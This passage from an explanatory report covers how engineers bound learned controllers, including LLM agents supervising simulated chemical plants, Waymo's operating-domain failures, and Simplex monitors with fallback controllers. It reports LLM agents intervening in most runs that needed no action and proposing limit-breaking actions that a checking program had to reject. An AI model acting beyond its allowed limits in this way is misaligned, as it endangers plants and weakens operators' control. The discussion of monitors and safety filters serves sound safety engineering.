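Engineers later made adaptive controllers stop adjusting when the error was small, or gradually pulled their gains back towards safe values. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues point out that most early answers to Rohrs were qualitative or held only locally, and that many needed the target to keep varying. The paper uses projection, which keeps the adjusted gains within fixed bounds. A cap of 10 on K, for example, would stop K before it climbed to 17.

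Hussain and colleagues proved that projection keeps the plant's behaviour bounded for any target, provided the neglected lag belongs to a class that includes the one Rohrs used. The bounded swings may still be larger than an operator would like. The cap that projection imposes is in effect an operating limit on the controller itself, and whoever sets it has to know something about what the model leaves out.

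Neural networks don't remove this requirement. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled part of the plant stays below δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖) and δ is below a threshold. Here Y and U are the measurements and commands. A larger network may describe the plant better and so reduce δ, but its output can also be more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how the two effects balance.

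### Controllers that can read the procedure

Language models differ from all these controllers because designers can give them the written rules. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave several models an operating procedure and put them in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could change targets within limits, switch on protective controls that engineers had prepared, do nothing, or shut the plant down. They couldn't move valves directly, and a program checked every action they proposed.

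The plant's basic automatic control failed in 15 of 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 supervising at a high reasoning setting, the plant stayed within its safety limits in all 39. It also stayed within them when Alhazmi removed the checking program, so the checks do not explain the result.

But a simple table of scripted responses kept the plant within its limits as often as the model did. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the right fault in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in only 2. Engineers had prepared a remedy for every dangerous fault, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the models would handle a fault without one.

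The models were worse at leaving the plant alone. Across four set-ups, they intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. In one of those runs, a series of permitted steps drained a vessel and tripped the plant. No model shut the plant down deliberately, even in the three runs that ended in a trip. Some of the models' proposals also broke fixed limits, and the checking program rejected between 3 and 27 of these per set-up.

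The models' responses depended on what their status report contained. When one product specification changed, Sonnet-5 took no action in any of three runs, and the product ended up far from its target. The report listed the target and the measurement side by side but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the product every time.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested weaker models on a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant, and most of the agents reduced this to between five and nine. In some set-ups, each agent had to record the evidence and procedure steps behind its proposal. A checking program often rejected these records because steps were missing or in the wrong order. These errors resemble an operator's skipped step, but the program caught them before anything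 happened.

One agent made a fault worse by lowering the target level of a leaking drum, which made the controls drain it even faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened. The simulator's clock paused while the agents worked, but some set-ups took several minutes to reach a decision, which could be too slow on a real plant.

Evidence is thinner for faults that the written procedure does not cover. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that agents usually relied on common sense in situations outside the procedure, and that their responses were not always accurate. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that plants also rely most on their operators for faults outside the procedure.

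### Many copies of one controller

Different crews can make different mistakes. In the simulator study by Roth and colleagues, about one crew in ten failed to identify the fault. If three crews worked independently, each with a 10% chance of missing it, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of a frozen network give the same command when they receive the same readings, so if each has a 10% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all three miss it is also 10%. A company that installs the same network in a thousand plants could have the same failure in all of them.

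Duplicating equipment helps only against faults that the copies don't share. The MH-96's duplicate electronics protected X-15-3 from a broken part, but duplicating a circuit doesn't help if the rule it follows is wrong.

Asking a language model to check its own proposals may have the same weakness. Vyas and Mercangöz had a second call to the same model approve or reject each action. Plant stops rose from 9 to 11 in one set of runs with GPT-5 nano, and from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The other three comparisons showed little or no change. In the two cases that got worse, fixed checks on evidence and procedure instead reduced the stops to 5 and 7. Each scenario ran only once per set-up, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

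### The case for learned controllers

People have weaknesses that a frozen network lacks. The operators at Grand Gulf spent 40 minutes on faulty valves without realising that a written rule required a shutdown, and Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96. A frozen network doesn't skip steps because of fatigue or distraction. Engineers can test it on far more simulated emergencies than any crew could practise, and the results remain valid as long as the simulator is accurate and the plant doesn't change. They can also apply a correction to every copy of the network.

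Not every trained model runs close to the limit. In dangerous runs of the chemical plant simulation, Sonnet-5 kept the peak pressure slightly lower than the expert-designed controller did and used about 19% less of one raw material. It gave up some production because its operating procedure put safety first.

Training can also include faults that an operator may never see in a career. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes training networks for the DIII-D tokamak with sensors randomly missing. The chance of losing a sensor ranged from 10% to 70% across different versions, and the researchers also ran experiments on the tokamak. This training teaches a network to work with whatever sensors remain, which the crews at Fukushima Daiichi had to learn to do during the accident.

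Adding disturbances during training doesn't always make a controller more robust. Shi and colleagues trained a second set of controllers with random disturbances added to their commands. These completed only 5 of 24 test runs, compared with 19 for the controllers trained without disturbances. The result may apply only to the kind and amount of disturbance they used, but it shows designers have to test whether such training helped.

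A controller can also practise only on faults that its simulator can produce. A simulator built from T2's own test results would not have included the second reaction at 390°F, so a controller could have practised handling a loss of cooling water thousands of times without encountering the reaction that destroyed the plant.

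## Do operating domains keep driverless cars out of conditions they cannot handle?

Simulations of city streets also leave things out, and driverless taxis are the largest test so far of whether operating limits can make up for that. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. On city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways because they kept entering lanes closed for roadworks, a problem that a recall in June was meant to fix.

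### What an operating domain covers

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which an automated car is approved to drive. It can specify road types, a maximum speed, a geographic area, hours of the day and weather. One domain might allow driving by day or night on city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour inside a marked area, but not in snow or thick fog.

In California, the company proposes the operating domain and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. Waymo's territory there once covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose, and the city of Los Angeles and a small area around it. In November 2025, the DMV extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

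An operating domain resembles an allowing limit, since the car may drive only where someone has approved it, but its categories are so broad that within each one it works more like a forbidding limit. A domain that includes freeways also includes freeways with a lane coned off, or with police holding back traffic, unless someone thought to exclude those conditions.

Some boundaries of an operating domain are easy to check. A car can compare its position with a stored map, and its operator can rule out a road before the trip starts. Other boundaries depend on conditions the car has to sense during the trip, such as how deep the water on the road is or which lane a row of cones closes. For these, the software that drives the car, much of it trained, also has to detect that the car is outside the domain.

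When some automated cars can't continue, a person in the driver's seat takes over. Waymo's cars are "Level 4", which IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) defines as doing all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. There may be nobody aboard, so a car that can't continue needs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stable stop in a place where a crash is less likely.

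Stopping in the lane is the simplest manoeuvre, but it leaves the car in the way of traffic. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to detect its surroundings correctly while it moves. Waymo's cars can also stop and send a question to remote staff.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with harm from cars whose parts are all working as designed. (A separate standard covers malfunctions.) It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. The examples here come from Waymo and Cruise, a former competitor:

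| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know the scenario** | One traffic light without power, which the car treats as a four-way stop | A flooded lane on a fast road |
| **Developers don't know it** | An odd situation that the car happens to handle well | A pedestrian trapped under a car that then pulls over, before October 2023 |

Developers can deal with a known dangerous scenario by improving the car or by excluding the scenario from its operating domain. They can do neither for an unknown one, so under the standard they first search for such scenarios through analysis, simulation and test driving. They will always miss some, and must then argue that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

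The method also depends on how people divide the world into scenarios. Waymo had prepared for a traffic light without power, but hundreds of its cars meeting such lights on the same evening turned out to be a different scenario.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) to the kerb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). She survived.

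In its recall filing the following month, Cruise said that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is usually sensible.

The car was on an ordinary street inside its approved domain, so the domain's boundary played no part in the accident. Judging from Chernobyl and LaSalle, a limit seems to need to cover the dangerous conditions, be measurable in time, be obeyed, and have a recovery that works in the state the plant has reached. Here the recovery failed and, like the shutdown rods at Chernobyl, caused much of the harm. The measurement it relied on was also wrong, because the software had misidentified the type of collision.

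CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that state and federal agencies found Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise lost its California permits and stopped testing nationwide, and General Motors closed it in December 2024.

Cruise had changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Staying put can also hurt people. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles an hour and stopped on top of it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that it stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. Neither staying put nor moving is safe in every situation, so the car has to detect where the injured person is to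 choose between them.

### The San Francisco power cut, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo (2026) explained the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers. The first dark signals appeared around noon and caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion.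 Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a queue like this, waits keep growing once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, cars wait for a few seconds. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, even though each car behaves exactly as it did before. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the newest faces a wait of five minutes.

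Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a category meant to cover cars that can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at most about 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that police, fire or other emergency crews had to move.

These figures are consistent with the company's explanation. According to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of them, about 5,400 crossings would have involved no long wait, and Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. So the cars could mostly handle the junctions, and the shared help desk was the bottleneck. But in its answer to the commission,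 Waymo didn't say how many staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so it's hard to tell how badly the system was overloaded.

Two of the four conditions failed here. The trouble came from the number of cars waiting at once, which the operating domain did not limit because it applied to each car separately. The recovery also failed, because stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one car but not for hundreds. Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

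A large power cut in a city is foreseeable, although Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". The company already knew that its cars would request help at dark traffic signals, but it apparently hadn't worked out how many requests would come at once. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer of them. Unlike the original limits, both measures apply to the fleet as a whole.

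### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

The freeway incidents are harder to excuse, because Waymo had known about the problem since April. It described the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) describe the later ones.

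| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software on 3,871 cars. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
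| 1 October–6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo narrowed its operating scope so that cars would meet fewer closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes |
| 11 November | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways |

The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. But on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

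The DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency's main complaint was that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made its corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that the problem is fixed. Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in its other cities, but it still tests there with trained staff at the wheel.

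In its June filing, Waymo said the May incidents happened because cars failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If a car doesn't recognise the roadworks, the second of the four conditions has failed, because nothing is measuring the limit. If it enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard, the third has failed, because the controller isn't obeying the limit. A person might also enter a closed lane in an emergency, but seven of Waymo's cars did so on one day.

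The first condition was not met in November. Waymo had redrawn its operating scope to reduce encounters with closures, but three of its cars were inside a closure within three days.

In ISO 21448's terms, closed lanes had moved from unknown to known by the end of April at the latest, but they were still unsafe. The June software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in a work zone, but it evidently didn't do so reliably enough. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that at the end of the month Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

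### How the crash record compares

Despite these failures, Waymo has a good safety record. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The human rate is based on police records and estimates of total traffic in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It then raises the rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

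Waymo has an interest in the answer, but IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

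Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison, so this one covers only surface streets and can't show whether the cars were safe on freeways. It also counts only harm that occurred, so eleven trips into closed lanes don't raise the injury total if no worker was in the way, and a blocked junction doesn't raise it either.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. An alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, but it reports about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58.

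The operating domain contributes to these numbers. The cities in the comparison have no appreciable snow, for example, so the record covers Waymo's software only within the domain that the company and its regulators chose. The record is good evidence that the software and the limits on its domain work together in the conditions those cars meet every day, but it is much weaker evidence about a rare condition that could affect many cars at once.

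The statistics are calculated as if crashes were independent, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake. In Phoenix in 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo made the same mistake and hit the same pickup, according to CNN.

### What a smaller domain can and cannot do

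Restricting the operating domain after an incident is useful because nobody has to understand the fault first. Waymo could take its driverless cars off freeways in a day, while the software fix for closed lanes was still unfinished weeks later. The restriction also works whatever caused the fault, because software can check whether a road is a freeway without recognising traffic cones.

Operating domains work less well when the boundary is a temporary condition, such as flooding. Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, even after detecting it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA recorded that all the affected cars had the change by 20 April 2026. But in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded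 streets. Weather limits depend on forecasts and on knowing which streets flood. Suspending service across a whole city during a storm is more reliable, but it loses the company much more business.

Without Waymo on the freeway, some riders will take a slower Waymo route through the city, and others will take the freeway with a human driver. We don't know whether this makes people safer overall, because nobody has published a good comparison of Waymo and human crash rates on freeways. California's decision still seems justified, because road workers had not agreed to take part in the experiment and Waymo had already had one chance to correct the fault.

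Deciding when to enlarge the domain again is harder. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and May, and each time it resumed after changing something. In June it resumed nine days after the first cars received the new software. Waymo could expand in small steps, as test pilots do, but a few weeks without trouble may only mean that the cars met few hazards such as closed lanes, or only easy ones. Waymo would learn more from miles driven through staged closures, with a specialist at the wheel, than from the same number of ordinary freeway miles.

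In its January 2026 filing about the power cut, Waymo also asked the Public Utilities Commission not to require a new 30-day attestation each time it changed its operating domain in ways that materially affected passenger safety plans. It argued that companies already operating had established their cars' on-road experience. That argument is reasonable when a company adds a few more streets of a familiar kind, but weak when it adds a new type of road, where the earlier experience may not apply.

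Some hazards occur almost everywhere the cars drive, so no practical domain can exclude them. Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's signals, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had already updated the software before the recall. School buses pose a similar problem because drivers must stop for them on ordinary streets when their red lights are flashing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

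## Can a simple safety controller bound a learned one?

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the company changed the software that drives them and found out on the road whether the change had worked. Engineers can also leave a learned controller as it is and put a simpler device between it and the system it controls. The device is meant to replace any command that would lead to harm. Fighter jets have carried a similar device since 2014, but it overrules the pilot rather than a learned controller.

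In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to pull out. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the dive ended less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such devices, opens with this incident. Auto GCAS works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, and engineers hope similar devices can protect an aircraft flown by a neural network, whatever the cause of the network's error.

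### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers on dangerous machines. It combines the learned controller with a monitor and a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify. The following happens in every control cycle, perhaps twenty times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the measurements and proposes a command.
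2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant out of harm from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.

The learned controller gets control back once the plant has recovered. Designers usually require the plant to be some distance from danger before this switch, because otherwise the two controllers may alternate many times a second and wear out the machinery.

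The plant is guaranteed to stay safe if it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. In every cycle, either the monitor approves a command that leads to another such state, or the fallback acts and brings the plant to one. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if they are random, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

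The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders upload code to steer its small robots, depends on a safety controller. Checking every user's program would take its staff too long, so the controller treats the programs as black boxes and alters any command that would make the robots collide.

However, the learned controller must not be able to interfere with the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran both on one chip but in separate compartments. The neural network ran under Linux, which is hard to secure and sometimes slow to respond, while the monitor and fallback ran in a protected compartment with predictable timing. If the network's output is late, the fallback can act without it.

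### Which states are safe?

A plant can be unharmed but already unable to avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour, which no driver could stop in time. The *safe set* therefore contains only the states from which, according to a model, some available command can keep the plant out of harm indefinitely. A *safety filter* is a component that replaces commands that would take the plant out of this set.

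Engineers often describe the safe set with a function h, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle d metres away. If its speed is v and its brakes can slow it at a rate of a, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. The room it has to spare is

h = d − v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that provide 6 m/s², the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 metres. When the obstacle is 100 metres away, h is 66.7 and the learned controller can do as it likes. At 33.3 metres h reaches zero, and a Simplex monitor must apply the brakes fully. (If it checks ten times a second, it has to act up to 2 metres sooner, because the car travels that far between checks.)

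### Braking gradually

A passenger in this car would notice nothing wrong until the emergency stop. A *barrier condition* makes the filter act more smoothly by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is near zero, and not at all when it is zero. If h fell as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve h₀e^(−γt), which approaches zero without crossing it.

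In the example, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed at the braking rate u, so dh/dt = −v + vu/a. Substituting this into the condition gives the least braking the filter will accept, u ≥ a(1 − γh/v). With γ set to 1 per second and the car still moving at 20 m/s, the results are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | None |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | None, but any closer requires some |
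| 43.3 m | 10 m | 3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

The filter changes the learned controller's command as little as it can. At 43.3 metres, it would let through a command to brake at 4 m/s², but would raise a command of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s². It gives a smoother ride than the simple switch, but starts to interfere 20 metres sooner. A larger γ would make it act later and more abruptly.

### Computing the safe set

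The formula for the car comes from school physics. For a more complicated plant, engineers can use *reachability analysis*, which works out which states can lead to which others. One way is to calculate backwards from a state that only just avoids harm. For example, a car that brakes fully and stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle was 3 metres away at 6 m/s one second before it stopped, 12 metres away at 12 m/s two seconds before, and 27 metres away at 18 m/s three seconds before. These points lie on the border of the safe set. A car that is closer at the same speed, or faster at the same distance, is outside it.

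The amount of computation grows quickly, because every extra variable multiplies the number of states, just as it multiplies the number of tests. Auto GCAS avoids computing the whole set. During the flight, it keeps predicting the path the jet would follow in one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain and starts the manoeuvre when the path, plus a margin, would touch the ground.

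A filter that predicts a manoeuvre in this way must ensure that the manoeuvre ends in a state where the plant can stay. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, for example in a level circle. Because the filter checks only one manoeuvre, it treats some states as unsafe even though a different manoeuvre would have worked. The further ahead the filter has to predict, the more an error in the model affects the result.

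### The same car on ice

Suppose the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The filter still uses 6 m/s² in its calculation, so it applies the brakes fully only when the obstacle is 33.3 metres away. The car needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 33.3), or about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

The proof correctly shows that a car with 6 m/s² of braking will stop in time, but this car could not brake that hard on the ice. Similarly, LaSalle's reactor did not have the stability its owner had calculated. The barrier condition would help a little because it starts braking at 53.3 metres, but even if the car used all the grip the ice offers from that point, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s or more.

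The measurements reveal the error too late. After one second of braking on ice, the car is 14.8 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 17 m/s, so h is −9.3. According to the model, h cannot fall during full braking, so its fall means the model must be wrong, but by then the car no longer has room to stop.

### Auto GCAS in service

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, though neither count is recent. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes.

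Both organisations helped build Auto GCAS, but there is good reason to believe that most of the saves are real. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to recover. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so if the system activates, the pilot has probably not noticed the danger.

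The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up, and it would then protect nobody. A neural network won't switch off its filter because of unnecessary interventions, so designers could give the filter wider margins. But the machine's owners may still ask for narrower margins if the filter keeps interrupting the machine's work.

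Auto GCAS also will not act in some conditions, such as when the jet is flying too slowly or its wings are at too steep an angle to the airflow, where the recovery manoeuvre might do harm. Pilots learn to stay out of most of these conditions, but a new learned controller might not, so we can't tell from the saves how well Auto GCAS would protect a jet flown by one.

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for tests. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that AI on board the jet evaded a simulated missile. Bailey's *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) reported in August that an AI agent had flown 27 intercepts against a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights.

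These flights are evidence that learned controllers can handle a real fighter, but the number of intercepts does not show how well a safety filter works. Judging a filter requires knowing how often it stepped in and what would have happened otherwise. The X-62A has also had pilots aboard as a fallback. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that they could switch off the AI during its first dogfights with a crewed F-16 but never needed to.

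### A robot that left the pavement

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how well a proof holds on real hardware. They built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its fallback was a simple steering formula, and they tried two versions of it.

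To certify a fallback, the researchers divided the robot's positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, they calculated a tube containing every path the robot could follow over the next 3.5 seconds. If the tube stayed within the 1-metre limit and ended in a central region already proved stable, they marked the cell as safe. If not, they split the cell and repeated the test on the smaller cells. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

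The researchers then tested the monitor by reversing the main controller's steering commands, so the robot turned away from its path when it should have turned back. They first ran 4,000 simulations using the equations from their proof. The monitor looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres.

They next tried a more detailed simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and then the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres. The first two columns of results are for a gentle bend with one fallback at a time. The last column also includes sharper bends and runs that used both fallbacks.

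| How far ahead the monitor looked | Detailed simulator | Real robot | Real robot, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 6.40 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 | 1.87 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

With the one-step check, the real robot broke the limit in every set-up, and its largest deviation was at least 5.4 metres each time. The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the monitor acted too late to keep the robot within the limit.

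Looking 15 steps ahead fixed this, but the researchers found that number by trial and could not have derived it from the proof. The limit therefore depends on test results, and a different surface or a heavier parcel might require more steps. Looking further ahead also makes the fallback take over sooner, which leaves the main controller less freedom.

Having two fallbacks didn't always help either. With a ten-step look-ahead, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but the robot broke the limit three times when the monitor could choose between them. Each time, the monitor had switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery.

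Finally, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and let it drive the robot along an urban test track. With a 12-step look-ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path over three runs, not counting false alarms at the start and finish. The fallback took control about once per run, for roughly a second at most. This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one with reversed steering because the network mostly drove well.

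The monitor needs little computing power. It took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, while the robot had 50 milliseconds for each control cycle. Nesti and colleagues also tested their design on real hardware, a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned part. They could calculate the safe region for the pendulum, but for the rover they set limits on speed and distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every danger a vehicle may meet.

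### Repairing a wrong model

Designers can plan for the worst case by adding an unknown disturbance to the model, setting a bound on its size, and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within the bound. If the car's braking could be anywhere from 3 to 6 m/s², the filter assumes 3 and acts at 66.7 metres, so the car stops in time on the icy road.

Assuming worst-case braking makes the car slower on every road with better grip. Suppose its sensors can detect an obstacle 60 metres away. To stop in time, the car can go no faster than √(2 × a × 60) m/s, where a is the braking deceleration the filter assumes. That limit is 97 km/h if the filter assumes 6 m/s², 68 km/h if it assumes 3 m/s², and 39 km/h if the designers also want to cover ice that allows only 1 m/s². The guarantee still holds only where the car can brake at least as hard as the filter assumes, so someone has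 to decide how bad the worst road can be.

A filter can also update its model from data. Jaime Fisac and colleagues described one in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019). It starts with cautious assumptions, relaxes them as measurements come in, and intervenes when new measurements no longer match its predictions. They tested it on a small drone that was learning to fly, and the drone backed away from a strong disturbance they introduced mid-flight.

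This recovers some of the lost performance, but it adds the assumption that the next stretch of road will be like the last one. A car that has measured good grip for ten kilometres can still come to an icy bridge. Ordinary driving also reveals little about how hard the car could brake. Braking gently at 2 m/s² shows that the road can provide at least 2 m/s², but not whether it could provide 6. Finding out would take a hard stop, which is unpleasant for passengers and may be dangerous.

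The third remedy is to vary the limits with the situation. The pavement robot can recover from a larger error on some bends than on others, so Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate safe region for each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor identifies the bends it could meet during a recovery and treats a state as safe only if it is safe on all of them. This gives the main controller more room than a single region that has to suit every bend.

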